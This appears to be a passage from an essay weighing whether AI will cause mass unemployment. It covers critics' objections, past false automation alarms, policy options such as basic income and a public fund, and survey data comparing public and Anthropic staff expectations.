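Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, probably makes the best criticism. He objects that the feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse, as if people would watch their position decline for decades without organising against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison: a new technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Past technologies have provoked conflict and reversals, and he expects AI to do the same. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, also points out that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

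Most pensioners no longer work, yet governments are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. But they rely on officials, judges and soldiers who would refuse to help cancel an election, and machines in those jobs might not refuse. Resistance also works better while people can still strike. Jedlička's criticism is a strong reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable, but it doesn't support waiting, since the resistance he expects would come from people who weren't complacent.

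### Reasons to leave it alone

Toby Walsh, the computer scientist who surveyed experts and the public in 2017, has responded to alarms like Vardi's by arguing that counting the jobs machines could do is not the same as forecasting unemployment. Some jobs won't be worth automating, new ones will appear, and people may work shorter hours, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. He also distrusts some of the estimates. Frey and Osborne's program gave bicycle repair a 94 percent chance of being automatable, although the work is fiddly and pays too little to attract much investment in robots.

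These objections are strong against predicting 50 percent unemployment by a particular date, but weaker against preparing for it. If there were half as much work, for example, a country could have everyone working half the hours or half the people working full time, and sharing the work evenly would take laws and negotiations.

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said that universities, companies and governments should instead be discussing the challenge to labour. His comparison is a good argument against working on a problem so remote that nobody can tell what would help, but machines already do some paid work, and economists can study the effects.

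Past false alarms are a better reason for doubt. In March 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. It warned that computers and automatic machines would create almost unlimited output with less and less human labour, and called for a guaranteed income for everyone. American unemployment then fell from about 5 percent to 3.5 percent by 1969, and more than twice as many Americans have jobs now as in 1964.

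A presidential commission reported on the same question in 1966 and concluded that technology eliminates jobs, not work. Although it rejected the alarm, it still considered some of the proposed measures worth adopting, and recommended a minimum income and two free years of education after high school.

a16z's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* adds John Maynard Keynes, who predicted a 15-hour working week almost a century ago, to the list of failed prophets. It notes that about a third of American workers were in farming in the early twentieth century and only about 2 percent by 2017, without permanent mass unemployment. More recently, travel agencies have lost about half their staff since 2000, but average pay in those that remain rose from 87 to 99 percent of the overall average. a16z is a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in reassuring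 people, but these facts don't depend on its motives.

Adjusting to automation takes time and requires other jobs for workers to move into. The move out of farming took most of a century, so many of the people who left were farmers' children choosing their first job. A change of the same size in thirty years would happen in the middle of people's careers. Past false alarms about automation should make us trust new ones a little less, but they were about machines that could do only a small part of human work.

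Mistaken preparation can do serious harm. From 1980 China limited most couples to one child, partly because its scientists had forecast disastrous overpopulation. Officials forced many women to have abortions or be sterilised, and the country now has a shrinking workforce. To take a milder case, if medical schools had stopped training radiologists when Hinton told them to, hospitals would now have a shortage that would take more than a decade to fix. Long lead times are a reason to start useful preparation early and to avoid policies that would take decades to reverse.

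### What would help whatever happens

Some measures would be useful with or without full automation, and others would make sense only if it came.

| Measure | If people keep most jobs | If machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|
| Better data on how firms use AI | useful | useful |
| Health insurance that doesn't depend on a job | useful | essential |
| Retraining | useful | mostly useless |
| A public investment fund | modest benefit | very useful |
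| A basic income high enough to live on | very expensive | probably necessary |

Retraining is the easiest measure for both sides to support. Vardi wanted more of it, and so does a16z. But it helps only if there are jobs to retrain for, so it is a good policy for the partial automation that a16z expects but not for the future that Vardi feared.

A basic income of $12,000 a year for each of about 270 million American adults would cost more than $3 trillion, or about a tenth of the country's output, before counting any savings on other benefits. That would be hard to justify while most adults can earn a living, but a government could build the payment system now and pay out small sums. It could also pass a law that raises the payments automatically if workers' share of national income falls below some level.

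A public fund is less of a gamble because it would own ordinary shares and bonds as well as AI companies. Citizens would still own these investments if full automation never came. If it did, much of the income that used to go to workers would go to owners of capital, and every citizen would own some. A tax on AI use is harder to judge. A high rate would discourage the use of tools that help people now, but a very low rate would at least put a system for collecting the tax in place.

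### Whether people are complacent

The public doesn't seem complacent about jobs. In 34 of the 37 countries covered by Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years than to increase it. In the median country, 46 percent expect fewer jobs, 9 percent expect more and 25 percent are unsure, according to Search Engine Journal's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*. The median share expecting fewer jobs is 55 percent in high-income countries and 36 percent in middle-income countries, where more people are unsure.

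Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. It rose fastest among people under 30, from 61 to 73 percent, according to its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Some Americans may even be too worried about the present, since AI has eliminated far fewer jobs than people think, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026).

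Pew's question, however, is about something much weaker than the capability claim, because someone who expects 2 percent fewer jobs gives the same answer as someone who expects none to be left. People also worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans expected job losses, but workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear. Among about 9,700 Claude users, only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and they worried more about junior colleagues (The New Indian Express, *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year*). This may be wishful thinking, but most workers would be right to expect to keep their jobs even if one job in ten disappeared.

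The public does not seem content with inaction either, so it is easier to accuse governments of complacency than voters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the American political spectrum say the government has done too little about AI.

The best evidence that people underestimate AI comes from a survey that Anthropic published in October 2026. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 American adults in August, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that only 5 percent of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with over half of Anthropic's staff. On average, the workers expected AI to be able to do 28 percent of their work, and the staff 75 percent.

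The type of job probably explains only a small part of the gap between the two groups. Both could be right, because they were asked about their own work, and a roofer and a programmer should give different answers. But TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that American workers in computing, engineering and science expected only 33 percent, and those who regularly use AI expected 40.

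Better knowledge of today's AI doesn't explain much of the gap between the two groups either. About a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. They disagreed about the future. Depending on the task, between 19 and 40 percent of Americans thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2 percent of the staff. If some of the public are complacent, they are probably among those who said "never", although a few of the tasks were very hard, such as making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

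The staff may be the ones who are mistaken. They see new models early and have larger budgets for using them, but they work at a company that is built around Claude and whose value depends on what people expect AI to do. Insiders' forecasts have been far too early before, including Simon's about all human work and Brin's about driverless cars. The staff's answers imply that the American economy will grow by 17.1 percent in 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. It last grew that fast during the Second World War. The public's answers imply growth of 5.4 percent, which is more than twice last year's 2.2 percent.

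Most of the staff also expected American unemployment to be above 12 percent in 2030, while most workers expected it to be no higher than about 8 percent. Even 8 percent would be nearly double the current rate of 4.2 percent. Nine in ten of the staff, but only 38 percent of Americans, expected AI to be able to carry out a scientific study on its own by 2027, so that disagreement should be settled sooner.
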